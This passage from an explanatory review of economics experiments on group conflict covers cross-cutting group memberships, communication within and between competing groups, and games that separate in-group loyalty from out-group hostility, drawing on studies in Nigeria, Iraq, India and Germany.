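| Black liberals | +24 | +7 | +4 | +9 |
| Black conservatives | not significant | not significant | not significant | +6 |

In the 2020 data, politics mattered most to every group large enough to test. Its effect sizes ranged from 0.11 to 0.38, compared with 0.04 to 0.10 for race, which is close to dominance. These are values of partial eta squared, the share of variation an effect explains after setting aside what the other effects explain. The data included only 48 Black conservatives, so the lack of a significant effect among them is weak evidence that there was none.

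Shared race often did not soften people's treatment of a political opponent. White liberals gave less to white conservatives, who shared their race, than to Black conservatives, who shared neither their race nor their politics. In 2020, Black liberals treated Black and white conservatives about equally badly. By 2022, they gave more to a Black conservative than to a white liberal. Willcox and colleagues speculate that the change reflects disappointment with white allies after the protests of 2020, but the two experiments also differed in their stakes, their recruitment and how they presented the partners.

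No single pattern fits all the results. The effects of arbitrary memberships add up on average, though Imada and colleagues' data show some sign of exclusion, while some real memberships matter much more than others. Imada and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kumar and others in which nationality determined how much Americans and Indians cooperated and gender made no difference. A cross-cutting membership may not weaken hostility if people care much more about the main divide.

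### A game of destruction in Kaduna

All these games measure giving, so the results are weak evidence about harm. *Can Social Contact Reduce Prejudice and Discrimination?* (Scacco and Warren, 2018) came closer to measuring harm, in a city where people had killed each other over the divide.

Kaduna, in Nigeria, has a Christian south and a Muslim north, separated by a river. Riots in 2000 killed at least 1,295 people, according to a government inquiry. Scacco and Warren drew a random sample of 849 men aged 18 to 25 from poor neighbourhoods with a history of violence. They randomly selected 549 of them to be offered a free computer course and kept the other 300 as a comparison group. They also randomly assigned about a third of those on the course to classes of their own religion and the rest to mixed classes.

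The course met for four hours a week for sixteen weeks. Each man shared a laptop with the same partner throughout, and in the mixed classes it was also random whether that partner shared his religion. Teachers never mentioned peace or prejudice, and the men did not know the purpose of the study. Partners got on well, and in the survey after the course, 92 percent of the men said they had been in touch with their partner since it ended. The answers were almost the same in mixed and single-religion classes.

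This design compares two kinds of second membership: belonging to a religiously mixed class, which crosses the religious divide, and belonging to a single-religion class, which follows it.

Four to six weeks after the course, the researchers interviewed 795 of the men at home. The men rated how well words such as "fanatical", "peaceful" and "dependable" described people of the other religion, and wrote their answers where the interviewer couldn't see them. Neither mixed classes nor partners of the other religion improved these ratings. The sample gave a better than 90 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the average in earlier research on contact. Neither kind of contact increased the men's empathy or their knowledge of the other religion's customs.

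The men also played two games, ten rounds of each, with other participants. Each player learned his partner's first name, which in Kaduna shows his religion, and men from the course also learned whether the partner was a classmate. In one game, the player divided 100 naira, about half a dollar, between himself and his partner. In the other, the partner had one or two 50-naira notes, and the player received 10 naira for each note he chose to destroy.

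Scacco and Warren modelled the destruction game on a riot, in which one person gains a little and another loses more. A player gains 10 naira for each note he destroys, and the other man loses 50. A purely selfish player would therefore destroy everything, unlike in the usual money-burning game, where destruction costs the player money. He holds back only if he values the other man's naira at more than a fifth of his own. Players destroyed something in 66 percent of rounds.

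In these behavioural measures, men from mixed classes discriminated significantly less against the other religion than men from single-religion classes. Compared with the 300 men outside the course, men from mixed classes discriminated barely less, while men from single-religion classes discriminated significantly more. Most of the difference between the two types of class therefore came from single-religion classes increasing discrimination.

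The weights in the contest model may explain why. Suppose that sharing a region and sharing a job each add 0.1 to the weight a person gives to somebody's earnings. Without the job membership, the northerners and southerners in the city each spend 325 tokens. If jobs follow the regional divide, spending rises to 400, because the new loyalty goes entirely to teammates. If jobs cross the divide, spending falls only to 300, because the loyalty goes to both sides and nearly cancels out. A cross-cutting membership therefore reduces spending much more when it replaces one that follows the divide (by 100 tokens) than when it is added to an existing conflict (by 25).

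Two features of the Kaduna results limit what they say about harm. Scacco and Warren measure discrimination, the difference between how a man treats the two religions. In the destruction game, they estimated

notes destroyed = α + β₁·M + β₂·M·R + β₃·R,

plus an adjustment for each round, where M is 1 for a man from a mixed class and R is 1 if his target is of the other religion. A negative β₂ means less discrimination, but the effect on harm to the other religion is β₁ + β₂. If β₁ were 0.1 and β₂ were −0.1, mixed classes would protect nobody from the other religion, and the men would merely destroy more of their own side's money. Less discrimination can therefore go with more destruction overall.

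The mixed and single-religion classes also differed in more than their membership. Men in mixed classes spent months in friendly contact with people of the other religion, and single-religion classes always had a teacher of the students' own religion. The experiment cannot separate the effect of feeling part of the same class from the effect of getting to know people, although contact without a joint task had not reduced hostility between the groups of boys in Sherif's camp.

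One possible reason that behaviour differed but opinions did not is that the single-religion classes strengthened the men's loyalty to their own religion. The prejudice questions covered only the other religion, so they would have missed this change, while the games would have detected it. Contact can reduce prejudice in other settings. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Contact Interventions are Effective at Reducing Prejudice* describes a meta-analysis of 37 papers that tested contact experimentally.

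Salma Mousa's 2020 experiment with football leagues in Iraq also found a gap between behaviour and attitudes. She assigned displaced Christians to all-Christian teams or to teams with some Muslims. Christians with Muslim teammates became more willing to train with Muslims and to vote for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship award. Their behaviour towards Muslims outside the league changed much less. They were not much more likely to visit a restaurant in a mainly Muslim city, and their attitudes did not change consistently.

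### People who share neither membership

A second membership may also just move the boundary between groups. A northern port worker may become friendlier towards southern port workers, but southern railway workers now differ from him in both region and occupation.

Whether overlapping memberships reduce total harm depends on whom people treat as outsiders. Suppose everybody burns the same amount of money belonging to each outsider. With one even divide, half the population are outsiders to any one person. If a second divide cuts evenly across the first, only a quarter share neither membership with that person. If one shared membership is enough for protection, total harm falls by half, and those who share neither would each have to lose twice as much to bring it back to the old level. But under exclusion, where a difference in either membership makes someone an outsider, three-quarters of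 the population are outsiders and total harm rises by half. The same pattern that lowered spending in the contest increases harm here, because people can single out anyone who differs from them.

The cooperation experiments can't show whether adding a second divide leaves people who share neither membership worse off, because Imada and colleagues ran the game only with two divides, not with one. They cite earlier research in which people favoured insiders over strangers but treated outsiders no worse than strangers, which suggests that full outsiders may lose little. But Chen and Li estimated that sorting people into groups lowered the weight they gave to outsiders' earnings, which suggests the opposite.

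Matt Lowe's 2021 experiment with cricket leagues in India comes closer to a test. Lowe randomly assigned men from different castes to teams, so some played alongside men of other castes and some played against them. Teammates of different castes had one membership in common, while opponents of different castes shared neither caste nor team. Playing on the same team increased friendships across castes, reduced favouritism towards a player's own caste and made trade between castes more efficient. Playing against men of other castes generally reduced cross-caste contact and made trade less efficient.

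The objection therefore has some force, at least when the new groups compete. Lowe measured friendship, favouritism and trade rather than destruction, and the effect of playing as opponents reflects both competition and the lack of a shared team. Taking part in the league still reduced the differences between castes overall, so the benefits of having teammates outweighed the harm from having opponents.

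## When does talking reduce conflict, and when does it make it worse?

An overlapping membership protects a rival only if people see those who share it as on their side. Talking can bring rivals onto the same side more directly, because people can make agreements with anyone who hears them. In most experiments on communication, messages are cheap talk, which means they are free to send and not binding. A player can promise to spend nothing on a contest and then spend everything she has. In a game with a single equilibrium, purely selfish players should therefore behave the same whether or not they can talk.

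*Communication, cooperation and collusion in team tournaments* (Sutter and Strassmair, 2007) describes an experiment by Harbring (2006) in which two people each chose a costly effort, and whoever chose the higher effort won a fixed prize. Players who could exchange messages beforehand chose about a quarter as much effort as players who could not.

An individual facing another individual can talk only to that rival, but members of a group can also talk to each other. Only one's own group can read within-group communication, while between-group communication reaches the rivals. We therefore can't infer from Harbring's result what groups will do, because a group may use its conversations to plan a truce or an attack.

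### The best effort depends on who is talking

Sutter and Strassmair ran a tournament experiment with 408 students at the University of Innsbruck. Each tournament had two teams of three, which stayed the same for ten rounds. In every round, each member chose an effort e between 0 and 100, which cost her e²/100 points. A team's output was the sum of its members' efforts plus a random number between −40 and 40. The team earned 1.5 points for each unit of output, and its members shared these points equally. The team with the lower output then paid the other 90 points, so each winner gained 30 points and each loser lost 30.

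If p is the probability that her team wins, a member can expect to earn

1.5 · (total effort of her team)/3 − e²/100 + 30p − 30(1 − p).

When the two teams make equal efforts, one more unit of effort raises p by 1/80, because the random numbers span a range of 80. The extra unit earns the member half a point as her share of the output. It also raises her expected earnings by 60/80 = 0.75 points, since she gets 60 points more if her team wins than if it loses. The unit costs her e/50 points, so a selfish member stops when e/50 = 1.25, which gives an effort of 62.5.

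To predict the effect of communication, Sutter and Strassmair assumed that people maximise the joint earnings of everyone they can talk to. If teammates can talk only to each other, each counts the whole 1.5 points of output, plus 180/80 = 2.25 points for the team's better chance of winning. Setting e/50 equal to the total of 3.75 gives e = 187.5, which is above the maximum of 100, so everyone should choose 100.

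If a member can talk only to one person on the other team, the prize doesn't matter to the pair, because whatever one wins the other loses. They count only the half point of output, so the best effort for the pair is 25. If all six members can talk, the prize again cancels out, but everyone counts the full 1.5 points of output, so the best effort is 75.

| Who can talk | Predicted effort | Observed effort | Average profit per round |
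|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 62.5 | 58.1 | 46.4 |
| Three separate pairs, each with one member from each team | 25 | 59.7 | 46.5 |
| All six players, in public | 75 | 75.8 | 50.4 |
| Players choose between a private team chat and a public chat | 75 to 100 | 81.3 | 49.4 |
| Teammates only | 100 | 89.3 | 50.1 |

Each version had 12 to 15 pairs of teams. Players could chat for eight minutes before each of the first two rounds and for four minutes before later ones. The rules forbade threats, side payments and anything that revealed who a player was.

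Talking to teammates raised effort by more than half, and average effort reached 97 in the ninth round. Effort was about 14 points lower when rivals could also read every message and join in than when only teammates could talk. This supports the idea that people take account of those they talk to, but the averages matched the predictions closely partly by luck. When everyone could talk in public, only 8 percent of choices were within 2.5 points of the predicted 75, while 31 percent were exactly 100.

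Sutter and Strassmair also ran a version with teams of two in which the best effort for the team was 85, below the maximum. Teammates who could talk chose an effort of 66.6 on average, and those who couldn't chose 51.3. The teammates who could talk took each other's earnings into account, but not fully.

### Why private talks between rivals failed

Talking in pairs across the teams had no detectable effect, although 61 percent of these players said that they had tried to coordinate with the other team. The feedback after each round may explain why. Players saw what each teammate had done but only the other team's total output, so a player who had promised a rival to make little effort could break the promise without the rival being able to prove it. The two players also couldn't promise anything on behalf of their teammates, whom they couldn't talk to, and they often used the chat to complain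 about those teammates.

Secret talks between one member from each side may not be enough, even when both members want a deal. But Sutter and Strassmair removed the within-team discussion that real negotiators rely on, so the result may not apply to a representative who can report back and persuade her own side.

When players could choose their channel, they used the private team chat in every round and the public one in only 46 percent of rounds, often just to say hello. In 8 percent of the coded conversations, somebody suggested lying to the other team. Effort was still lower when teams used the public chat to agree on joint action, averaging 70.0 compared with 84.2 when they made no agreement, though some of this difference may reflect the kind of teams that reach agreements. A public channel reduces conflict less when each side can also discuss in private whether to honour what it says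 there.

### Peace for the rivals can be collusion

Effort in this tournament produces output, so less effort doesn't mean less destruction. An employer who set up the tournament to get more work out of her staff would regard a deal between the teams as collusion, because the rivals would be cooperating at her expense. The players hardly gained from it. When all six could talk, they produced less than when only teammates could, and earned 50.4 points a round instead of 50.1.

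Sutter and Strassmair advise companies to help team members talk to each other but restrict talk between competing teams. They mention that Sony Music scheduled the weekly conference calls of its competing labels for the same time, possibly to stop the labels from coordinating.

Two groups that talk and agree to take turns winning save the same effort whether or not it would have produced anything. This is good or bad depending on what the effort would have produced and for whom. In a group contest where the tokens people spend produce nothing, the agreement would bring peace. But if two architects' offices agree to submit rough sketches for a tender, they save themselves wasted work while their client gets a worse building.

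In another version of the tournament, Sutter and Strassmair chose payoffs so that all the players would earn more if everyone held back. With two people on each team, the equilibrium effort was 42.6, and the best effort for all four was 29. Effort averaged 44.0 with open talk and 46.8 without any. In the regression estimates, talk reduced effort by about 9 points in the first round, but the gap had closed by the eighth. Even so, average profits were 22.3 points a round with talk and 8.5 without, partly because effort varied less with talk. The cost of effort rises with its square, so uneven efforts cost more than even ones with the same average.

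### When all the spending is waste

In *Communication and efficiency in competitive coordination games*, Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang (2012) tested communication in a contest where spending produces nothing. Two groups of three competed for 30 rounds. Each member had 60 tokens per round, and each member of the winning group received a prize of 60. The chance of winning worked as in the ordinary lottery contest, except that only the smallest amount spent by any member counted for the group (the weakest-link rule). If three teammates spend 10, 12 and 15 tokens, the group competes with 10, and the extra 7 tokens have no effect.

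Under this rule, a member has no reason to spend more than her teammates, because her extra tokens don't count. If everyone on both sides spends the same amount, up to v/4 = 15 tokens, she also has no reason to spend less, because the drop in her group's chance of winning would outweigh the tokens she saved. Any common level from 0 to 15 is therefore an equilibrium. If everyone spends x, each player gains 30 − x on average above her endowment, so zero is the best equilibrium for the players and 15 is the worst.

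Peace is also much more stable here than in a contest that adds up each group's tickets. If nobody is spending, one member who buys a ticket changes nothing, because her group is still credited with zero tickets. A group can start a fight only if all three members buy tickets, and a private chat makes that easy to arrange.

The numbers below come from that experiment and a follow-up, *Asymmetric and Endogenous Within-Group Communication in Competitive Coordination Games* (Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang, 2015), which added a version where only one group could talk. Each version had eight pairs of groups.

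| | Tokens spent per member | Tokens that counted for the group | Gain above the endowment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group can talk | 11.2 | 8.3 | 18.8 |
| Only one can talk: the talking group | 14.0 | 13.6 | 22.7 |
| Only one can talk: the silent group | 11.3 | 8.9 | 12.0 |
| Both groups can talk internally | 20.1 | 18.9 | 9.9 |

When both groups could talk internally, members spent 80 percent more than without talk and earned about half as much. Talk reduced mismatched spending, with the tokens that had no effect falling from 2.9 to 1.3 per member. But the groups coordinated on spending even more than in the worst equilibrium. A drop in free-riding can't explain the higher spending, because members don't benefit from free-riding under the weakest-link rule.

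When only one group could talk, the silent group spent about as much as groups did when nobody could talk, but it gained about a third less because it won less often. Average spending across both groups rose by only about 13 percent. One-sided communication mostly shifted prizes to the group that could talk, rather than destroying their value as two-sided communication did.

Messages between the groups, by contrast, made competition less destructive and raised earnings in the 2012 experiment by Cason and colleagues.

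Leibbrandt and Sääksvuori (2012), in *Communication in intergroup conflicts*, found the same pattern in a repeated contest where a group's effort was the sum of its members' spending. Compared with groups that couldn't talk at all, groups spent significantly more when members could talk only within their own group. They spent significantly less when members could also talk between groups, because the groups took turns winning.

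Taking turns costs almost nothing, since the group whose turn it is buys one ticket and the other buys none. It also gives both sides the same number of prizes, which a coin toss does only on average. But it works only if people keep their word. Suppose the prize is 1,000 tokens per member and group B has bought its one ticket. A member of group A who buys 31 tickets wins the prize for her group with probability 31/32 and expects to gain about 938 tokens. The other side finds out only after the round, so a purely selfish player would stick to the arrangement only if she cared enough about later rounds.

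### Why groups want to talk even when it costs them

If internal talk leaves both groups poorer, they might agree to do without it. In the follow-up experiment, Cason and colleagues let 24 groups choose whether to talk. Each group first played ten rounds without communication. Its three members then voted on whether to open an internal chat for the next ten rounds, and voted again before the last ten. The chat opened only if all three voted for it.

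In the first vote, 65 of 72 participants wanted to talk, and 17 groups opened a chat. Those numbers rose to 68 and 20 in the second vote. Only one group that had been able to talk gave it up, after losing most of its contests despite spending more than its rival. Groups that had chosen to talk spent about as much as groups that the experimenters had simply allowed to talk.

Groups may have voted for a chat because they expected it to help them. If both groups are silent and spend 8 tokens per member, everyone earns 60/2 − 8 = 22. If the members of one group can coordinate, their best reply is to spend about 14 each. They then earn 60 · 14/22 − 14, or about 24, while members of the silent group earn about 14. If the rival opens a chat too, each member should spend 15 and earn 15. In theory, a group never does worse by opening its chat, but both groups would be better off if neither did. Cason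 and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma.

But the earnings in the table above only partly support this reasoning. Against a silent rival, groups with a chat earned 22.7 tokens, compared with 18.8 for groups without one. Against a talking rival, groups with a chat earned 9.9, compared with 12.0 for groups without one. Neither difference is statistically significant, and the second gives no sign that groups benefited from opening a chat in self-defence. The theory goes wrong because it assumes that talking groups maximise their earnings, when they actually overspent.

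Cason and colleagues think strategy alone is unlikely to explain such a one-sided vote. Some people may like chatting, especially when it is free. Others may care about winning or about beating the other group. One player wrote that "we might earn 10 francs less, but we can increase chances of winning" (francs were the laboratory currency). When everyone in a group thinks like this, talking within the group gives members what they want, although it costs them money. Members may also enjoy belonging to a group, and some wrote messages praising their own side and calling the other stupid.

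Inexperience explains less of the support for the chat than one might expect. At the first vote, no participant had yet seen the effects of talking. By the second vote, most had played ten rounds with a chat, and support had grown.

### Fear and greed

Groups can compete out of fear of what the other side will do or out of greed, hoping to take advantage of it. Bornstein and Gilula, in *Between-Group Communication and Conflict Resolution in Assurance and Chicken Games*, separated these motives in games between two groups of three. Fear was the only reason to compete in the assurance game, and greed was the only reason in the game of chicken. The table shows the difference using made-up payoffs to a group.

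| | Assurance | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Neither group fights | 3 | 2 |
| Only the other group fights | 0 | 1 |
| Only one's own group fights | 2 | 3 |
| Both groups fight | 1 | 0 |

In the assurance game, a group that attacks a peaceful rival gets 2 instead of 3. It fights only because being attacked without fighting back is the worst outcome. In the chicken game, a group gains by attacking a peaceful rival but is better off giving in if the rival is going to fight.

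Bornstein and Gilula's players discussed the game within their own group, met with the other group, and then talked within their own group again. Each player then decided whether to contribute to their group's effort. No one contributed in the assurance game, so every group reached complete peace, but 78 percent of players contributed in the chicken game.

The payoffs explain why a promise to hold back is more useful in the assurance game. If the rivals believe it, they will hold back too, and the group that made the promise then does best by keeping it. In chicken, rivals who believe the promise gain by attacking, so the promise gives them a reason to attack. Even if both groups promise peace, a group that expects the other to keep its promise does better by breaking its own. Bornstein and Gilula conclude that talks between groups are highly effective when the motive for conflict is fear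 and useless when it is greed. The contrast between the games strongly supports the claim that the motive matters. But showing that talk is useless in chicken would also require knowing how many people contribute in the same game without talk.

Group contests involve both greed and fear. A group can be tempted to spend because a single ticket wins the prize if its rivals spend nothing, and it can be afraid not to because it is certain to lose if they spend the equilibrium amount. The results in chicken suggest that talks should fail in contests, but Leibbrandt and Sääksvuori's groups reached peace. This is most likely because they played many rounds and could take turns winning the prize, whereas in a single decision the side that gives in gets nothing in return.

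### Talks that begin after the fighting

In the experiments so far, players could usually talk before they had fought. In *Communication and Conflict Management* (2015), Eisenkopf had pairs compete for ten rounds before any of them could talk. The players were individuals rather than groups. Each had 1,000 points per round for 50 rounds, and the equilibrium was to spend 250 per round. Some pairs could chat for a minute before each of rounds 11 to 25, but could not talk in the remaining rounds.

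Eisenkopf also varied the prize. In one setting, the winner of every round received 1,000 points. In the other, the computer drew one round at the end of the experiment, and only the winner of that round received a prize, 50,000 points, worth 25 euros. The average prize per round and the equilibrium are the same in both settings. Eisenkopf counted a conflict as settled if spending averaged no more than one point over the last five rounds of a phase.

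| | Spending, rounds 1–10 | Spending, rounds 11–25 | Spending, rounds 26–50 | Settled by round 25 | Settled at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize every round, no talk | 275 | 227 | 198 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Prize every round, talk | 260 | 32 | 29 | 13 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
| One big prize, no talk | 226 | 223 | 239 | 1 of 13 | 1 of 13 |
| One big prize, talk | 240 | 51 | 63 | 9 of 13 | 4 of 13 |

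Talking cut spending to a small fraction of its earlier level in both settings. Most of the reduction lasted through 25 rounds without communication, even though participants could not enforce their promises or repeat them.

Settlements were harder to reach and keep when there was one indivisible prize. In Eisenkopf's experiment, 70 percent of conflicts with a prize every round ended in a settlement, compared with 42 percent of conflicts over one big prize. These figures include versions in which a third party joined the chat, which made no detectable difference. When there are many prizes, players can expect to share them about equally, or exactly if they take turns. With one big prize, they can agree on equal chances, but one of them will still get 25 euros more than the other. Players who care about equal outcomes and not just equal chances have less reason to keep such an agreement.

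Bitter conflicts were also somewhat harder to settle. For every 100 extra points that a pair had spent in the first ten rounds, they spent about 16 points more while they could talk and 15 points more afterwards. But Eisenkopf did not assign pairs to a mild or an intense start. Aggressive people spend more both before and after talks, so the difference may reflect their temperament rather than a lasting effect of the earlier fight.

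Eisenkopf's players had no teammates with whom to plan an attack in private, so his results may be too optimistic for groups.

### Unequal groups and uncertain strength

When groups differ in size, communication within them can change who wins. In Zhang (2016), a larger and a smaller group competed for a prize that the winners shared equally. Without communication, the larger group won only half the time because its members coordinated badly. Non-binding communication solved this problem, and members contributed about as much as in a control version that required them to decide unanimously.

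The chat records in a related dissertation, *Essays on the effects of communication on group decision making*, suggest that the large group did best when its members named who would not contribute in a given round and rotated this role. Talk within a group does not have to raise everyone's spending, because where only some members are needed to win, it can also save the others from wasting their contributions.

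Whether talking reduces conflict may depend on what the groups know about each other. In the 2025 experiment *Effect of communication in heterogeneous group contests*, competing groups had different costs of effort or valued the prize differently. Chat raised effort when the groups had complete information about these differences. When their information was incomplete, chat lowered effort, especially in the group with the advantage, and reduced overspending.

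The experimenters suggest that uncertainty and poor coordination may outweigh the benefits of cheap talk. Alternatively, discussion may have stopped members from overspending out of caution. A strong group that doesn't know its rival is weak may spend too much to be safe, and a teammate who questions the need for it could save everyone money. The drop in effort should last if talk corrects this mistake, but may disappear with practice if talk merely confuses the group.

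In either case, the result shows that talking within a group does not always make conflict worse. The evidence that it does comes from contests between evenly matched groups that knew each other's costs and prizes.

### What people say to each other

Talk might reduce conflict because people feel bound by promises, because they learn what to expect from each other, or because they come to see their rivals as part of a wider group. Chat records offer some evidence on each explanation. Sutter and Strassmair had two assistants sort the messages from their tournament into eleven categories, such as proposals for equal effort and appeals to fairness. The assistants' initial judgements agreed only moderately (the average correlation was 0.57), so small differences between the categories mean little.

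There is strong evidence that people keep their promises. When someone proposed that everyone on a team put in the same effort, the members agreed about 85 percent of the time, and they broke only about one in ten of these agreements. Most of the breaches came in the last round, when nobody could retaliate, so people kept their word partly out of concern about the future. But people keep promises to fight as well as promises to make peace. In the version where only teammates could talk, each member put in about 7 points more effort when someone proposed equal effort.

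Promises are also harder to keep when they conflict. When all six players could talk in public, 38 percent said a teammate had cheated them, and 28 percent admitted cheating a teammate. When only teammates could talk, the figures were 17 and 10 percent. With public talk, some players may have promised restraint to everyone and effort to their own team, but the questionnaire did not cover this.

Shared expectations explain the results better where nobody benefits from breaking an agreement. In the assurance game, the groups only needed to believe that the others would hold back. Under the weakest-link rule, teammates only needed to know how much the others would spend, and talking helped them spend the same amount. Expectations may also explain why Eisenkopf's settlements held after the conversations ended, since after 15 peaceful rounds each player had good reason to expect another peaceful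 round.

To reduce conflict, talk also has to create specific expectations. In Sutter and Strassmair's public chat, appeals not to compete were associated with about 4 points less effort, and proposals to take turns with 9 points less. Proposals that both teams choose the same effort were associated with 5 points more, perhaps because two teams can match each other at 100 as easily as at 50. These figures don't estimate the effect of sending a particular message, because people who suggest taking turns may be more peaceful to begin with.

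The evidence that talking gives players a wider sense of group is mixed. Players who could all talk in public described their relationship with the other team as neutral on average, while players who could talk only to teammates called it fairly competitive. But players answered after the tournament, and may have described the other team as less competitive because it had competed less. In the contests Cason and colleagues studied, talking within groups seems to have narrowed players' sense of group. When both groups could talk internally, someone proposed competing harder in 33 percent of conversations and holding back in 23 percent.

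Personal messages without promises seem to achieve little by themselves. British and immigrant students sent ready-made messages of this kind, which did not lower average bids. Bhaumik and colleagues suggest, however, that such messages may ease the most intense conflicts when rivals know each other's identity. This idea would be worth testing on groups, but Sutter and Strassmair's pairs could say far more to each other than a ready-made sentence, and their teams competed just as hard.

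## Does it help to let people support their own group without harming the other?

Talking to teammates made many contests more destructive, but in those games members could help their group only by fighting. Someone who cares about her teammates therefore buys tickets even if she has nothing against the rivals. If most people are like her, giving them another way to help their own side should reduce the harm, even if their feelings about the rivals don't change.

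### Separating loyalty from hostility

Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008), in *"In-Group Love" and "Out-Group Hate" as Motives for Individual Participation in Intergroup Conflict*, designed the intergroup prisoner's dilemma–maximizing difference game (IPD-MD) to test this. In the original intergroup prisoner's dilemma, every contribution harms the other group. The IPD-MD adds a pool that helps the contributor's own group without affecting the other group.

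Weisel (2015), in *Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict*, later ran the game in Jerusalem with ten tokens per player. In groups of three, each token had these effects, in shekels:

| Where the player puts a token | Herself | Each of her two teammates | Each of the three rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Own-group pool | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Harmful pool | +1 | +1 | −1 |

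Suppose each person starts with ten tokens, worth 20 shekels if kept, and only Anna contributes hers. If she puts all ten in the own-group pool, she ends up with 10 shekels, her teammates with 30 each and the rivals with 20 each. If she uses the harmful pool instead, she and her teammates end up with the same amounts, but each rival drops to 10. The harm gains her group only a bigger total lead, 40 shekels instead of 10.

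A selfish player keeps all their tokens in the IPD-MD, as in the ordinary IPD. But the six players together now do best if everybody puts all their tokens into the own-group pool, whereas in the ordinary IPD they do best if nobody contributes. Each player then earns 30 shekels, compared with 20 if they all keep their tokens and nothing if they all put them into the harmful pool.

Suppose a player gives weight a to each teammate's earnings and weight b to each rival's. A token in the own-group pool costs her 1 shekel and brings her teammates 2, so she prefers contributing it to keeping it if 2a > 1. A token in the harmful pool has the same effects but also takes 3 shekels from the rivals, so she prefers contributing it there to keeping it if 2a − 3b > 1. Her choice between the two pools depends only on the sign of b, because harming the rivals costs her nothing extra. Even a slight dislike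 of them (b < 0) makes her prefer the harmful pool to the own-group pool.

A player with a = 0.6 and b = 0 contributes in the ordinary IPD and harms the rivals without wanting to. In the IPD-MD, she contributes to the own-group pool instead. A player with a = 0.6 and b = 0.1 keeps her tokens in the ordinary IPD, because 1.2 − 0.3 is less than 1, but contributes to the own-group pool in the IPD-MD. If players are like these two, adding the own-group pool should both reduce harm and increase cooperation.

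### What people do when they have the choice

In Weisel and Böhm's *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups* (2015), players put about 30 percent of their tokens into a pool that harmed the other group when it was the only pool available, and about 6 percent when they could also contribute to a pool that helped their own group without harming the other. Harm fell by about four-fifths, although total contributions rose. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv also found both effects.

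Some groups could discuss the game among themselves before playing. Weisel and Zultan (2020) note in a poster on *Perceptions of conflict* that these groups contributed more to the own-group pool but not to the harmful one. In the contests that Cason and colleagues studied, private talk within both groups nearly doubled spending. This difference fits the idea that discussion strengthens people's commitment to their own group, and that this commitment leads to fighting when the game offers no other way to act on it.

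In 2012, Halevy, Weisel and Bornstein tested whether the result holds after groups have been in conflict. Two groups of three played repeatedly, after a first phase that gave half the groups a history of peaceful coexistence and the other half a history of heightened conflict. During the hostile phase, players could help their group only through the harmful pool. When the own-group pool became available afterwards, it again reduced conflict. Weisel and Böhm report that even groups with a hostile past behaved much like those in the one-off game. Across the 2008 and 2012 experiments, players who had an alternative put only 4 to 6 percent of their tokens into the harmful pool, although they contributed 35 to 55 percent in total.

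With the payoffs in the table above, if players put 30 percent of their tokens into the harmful pool, as in the ordinary IPD, they earn an average of 14 shekels each, 6 less than if they had all kept their tokens. If the own-group pool is added and they put 29 percent into it and 6 percent into the harmful pool, they earn 21.7 shekels, 1.7 more than if they had all kept their tokens.

The hostile history in the 2012 experiment consisted of a few rounds with costly payoffs. In those rounds, players could help their teammates only by harming the other group, so they may not have held the harm against each other. In real conflicts, however, people often believe that the other side had a choice.

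### Football fans and party supporters

Weisel and Böhm therefore recruited groups with a real rivalry. In their first experiment, 395 fans of four German football clubs took part online. Each fan was grouped with two others from the same club and faced three fans of that club, an ordinary competitor or a bitter historic rival, such as Schalke for a Dortmund fan. Fans could keep 40 euros or put them into one of two pools. Both pools gave 20 euros to everyone in the fan's group, including the fan, but the harmful pool also took 20 euros from each member of the other group. Only six participants, drawn at random, received the money.

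In the ordinary IPD, 58 percent of the fans contributed and so harmed the other group. When they could also give to the own-group pool, 23 percent chose to harm the other group and 56 percent helped their own group without harming the other. The extra pool therefore reduced harm among real rivals too, but several times as many fans chose harm as in the earlier laboratory groups.

Weisel and Böhm also ran a version in which people could show hostility by withholding help. The own-group pool worked as before, but the other pool paid 20 euros to every member of both groups. Helping the rivals cost the contributor and her teammates nothing, so the only effect of choosing the own-group pool was to deny each rival 20 euros.

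The second experiment had the same design, with 1,550 German students who supported one of four mainstream parties. Some faced supporters of their own party, its usual coalition partner or a party from the opposing camp. Others faced supporters of the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD), which the students considered morally opposed to them. The table shows how many contributors chose the hostile pool. The figures are calculated from Weisel and Böhm's regression estimates and set aside differences between particular clubs and parties.

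| Members of the other group | Fans who harmed | Fans who withheld help | Students who harmed | Students who withheld help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same club or party | 33% | 13% | 11% | 15% |
| Weak rivals | 22% | 37% | 11% | 29% |
| Strong rivals | 33% | 67% | 17% | 33% |
| Far-right NPD | – | – | 49% | 85% |

Fans were as likely to harm supporters of their own club as supporters of its most hated rival. The estimate is imprecise, so there could be a sizeable difference, but it suggests that much of the harm had little to do with the rivalry. Some fans may have wanted to finish ahead of whoever was on the other side, and others may have misread the payoffs.

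Hostility towards strong rivals reappeared when fans could express it by withholding help. Weisel and Böhm report that 60 percent of all fans who faced a strong rival, including those who kept their money, withheld help. Students also withheld help more when the rivalry was strong, but strong rivalry had no significant effect on harm.

A player who based her choices only on what everyone would earn wouldn't behave this way. If she disliked the rivals and was willing to contribute, she would withhold help in one version and do harm in the other. Harm should even be slightly more common, since a spiteful player who cares little about her teammates might pay to hurt the rivals but would not pay merely to withhold help. Under strong rivalry, harm was instead less common than withholding help, so people seem reluctant to do harm themselves, even when they dislike the victims. Weisel and Böhm suggest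 that people may judge harmful acts more severely than harmful omissions.

This reluctance limits what an own-group pool can achieve. A contribution that withholds help leaves the three rivals with 60 euros less than they could have had, the same amount that a harmful contribution takes from them. If two villages share a canal and one works only on its own stretch, it harms nobody directly, but the other village may still lose its crop.

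The NPD results show that reluctance to harm the other group can also weaken. About half of the students who contributed chose to harm NPD supporters, although they could have helped their own group just as much without doing so. The own-group pool still reduced the share of all students who harmed NPD supporters, from about 50 percent in the ordinary IPD to roughly 30 percent, according to the same regression estimates. This drop was much smaller than in the laboratory groups. The estimates also cover only one side of the conflict, because Weisel and Böhm excluded the few NPD supporters who responded.

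### The chance to help before the chance to harm

Weisel's 2015 experiment in Jerusalem tested whether people harm less if they first have the chance to help. Each of 144 students played the harming version and the helping version once, and half of them played the helping version first. They received no feedback between the two, and a coin toss decided which version counted for payment.

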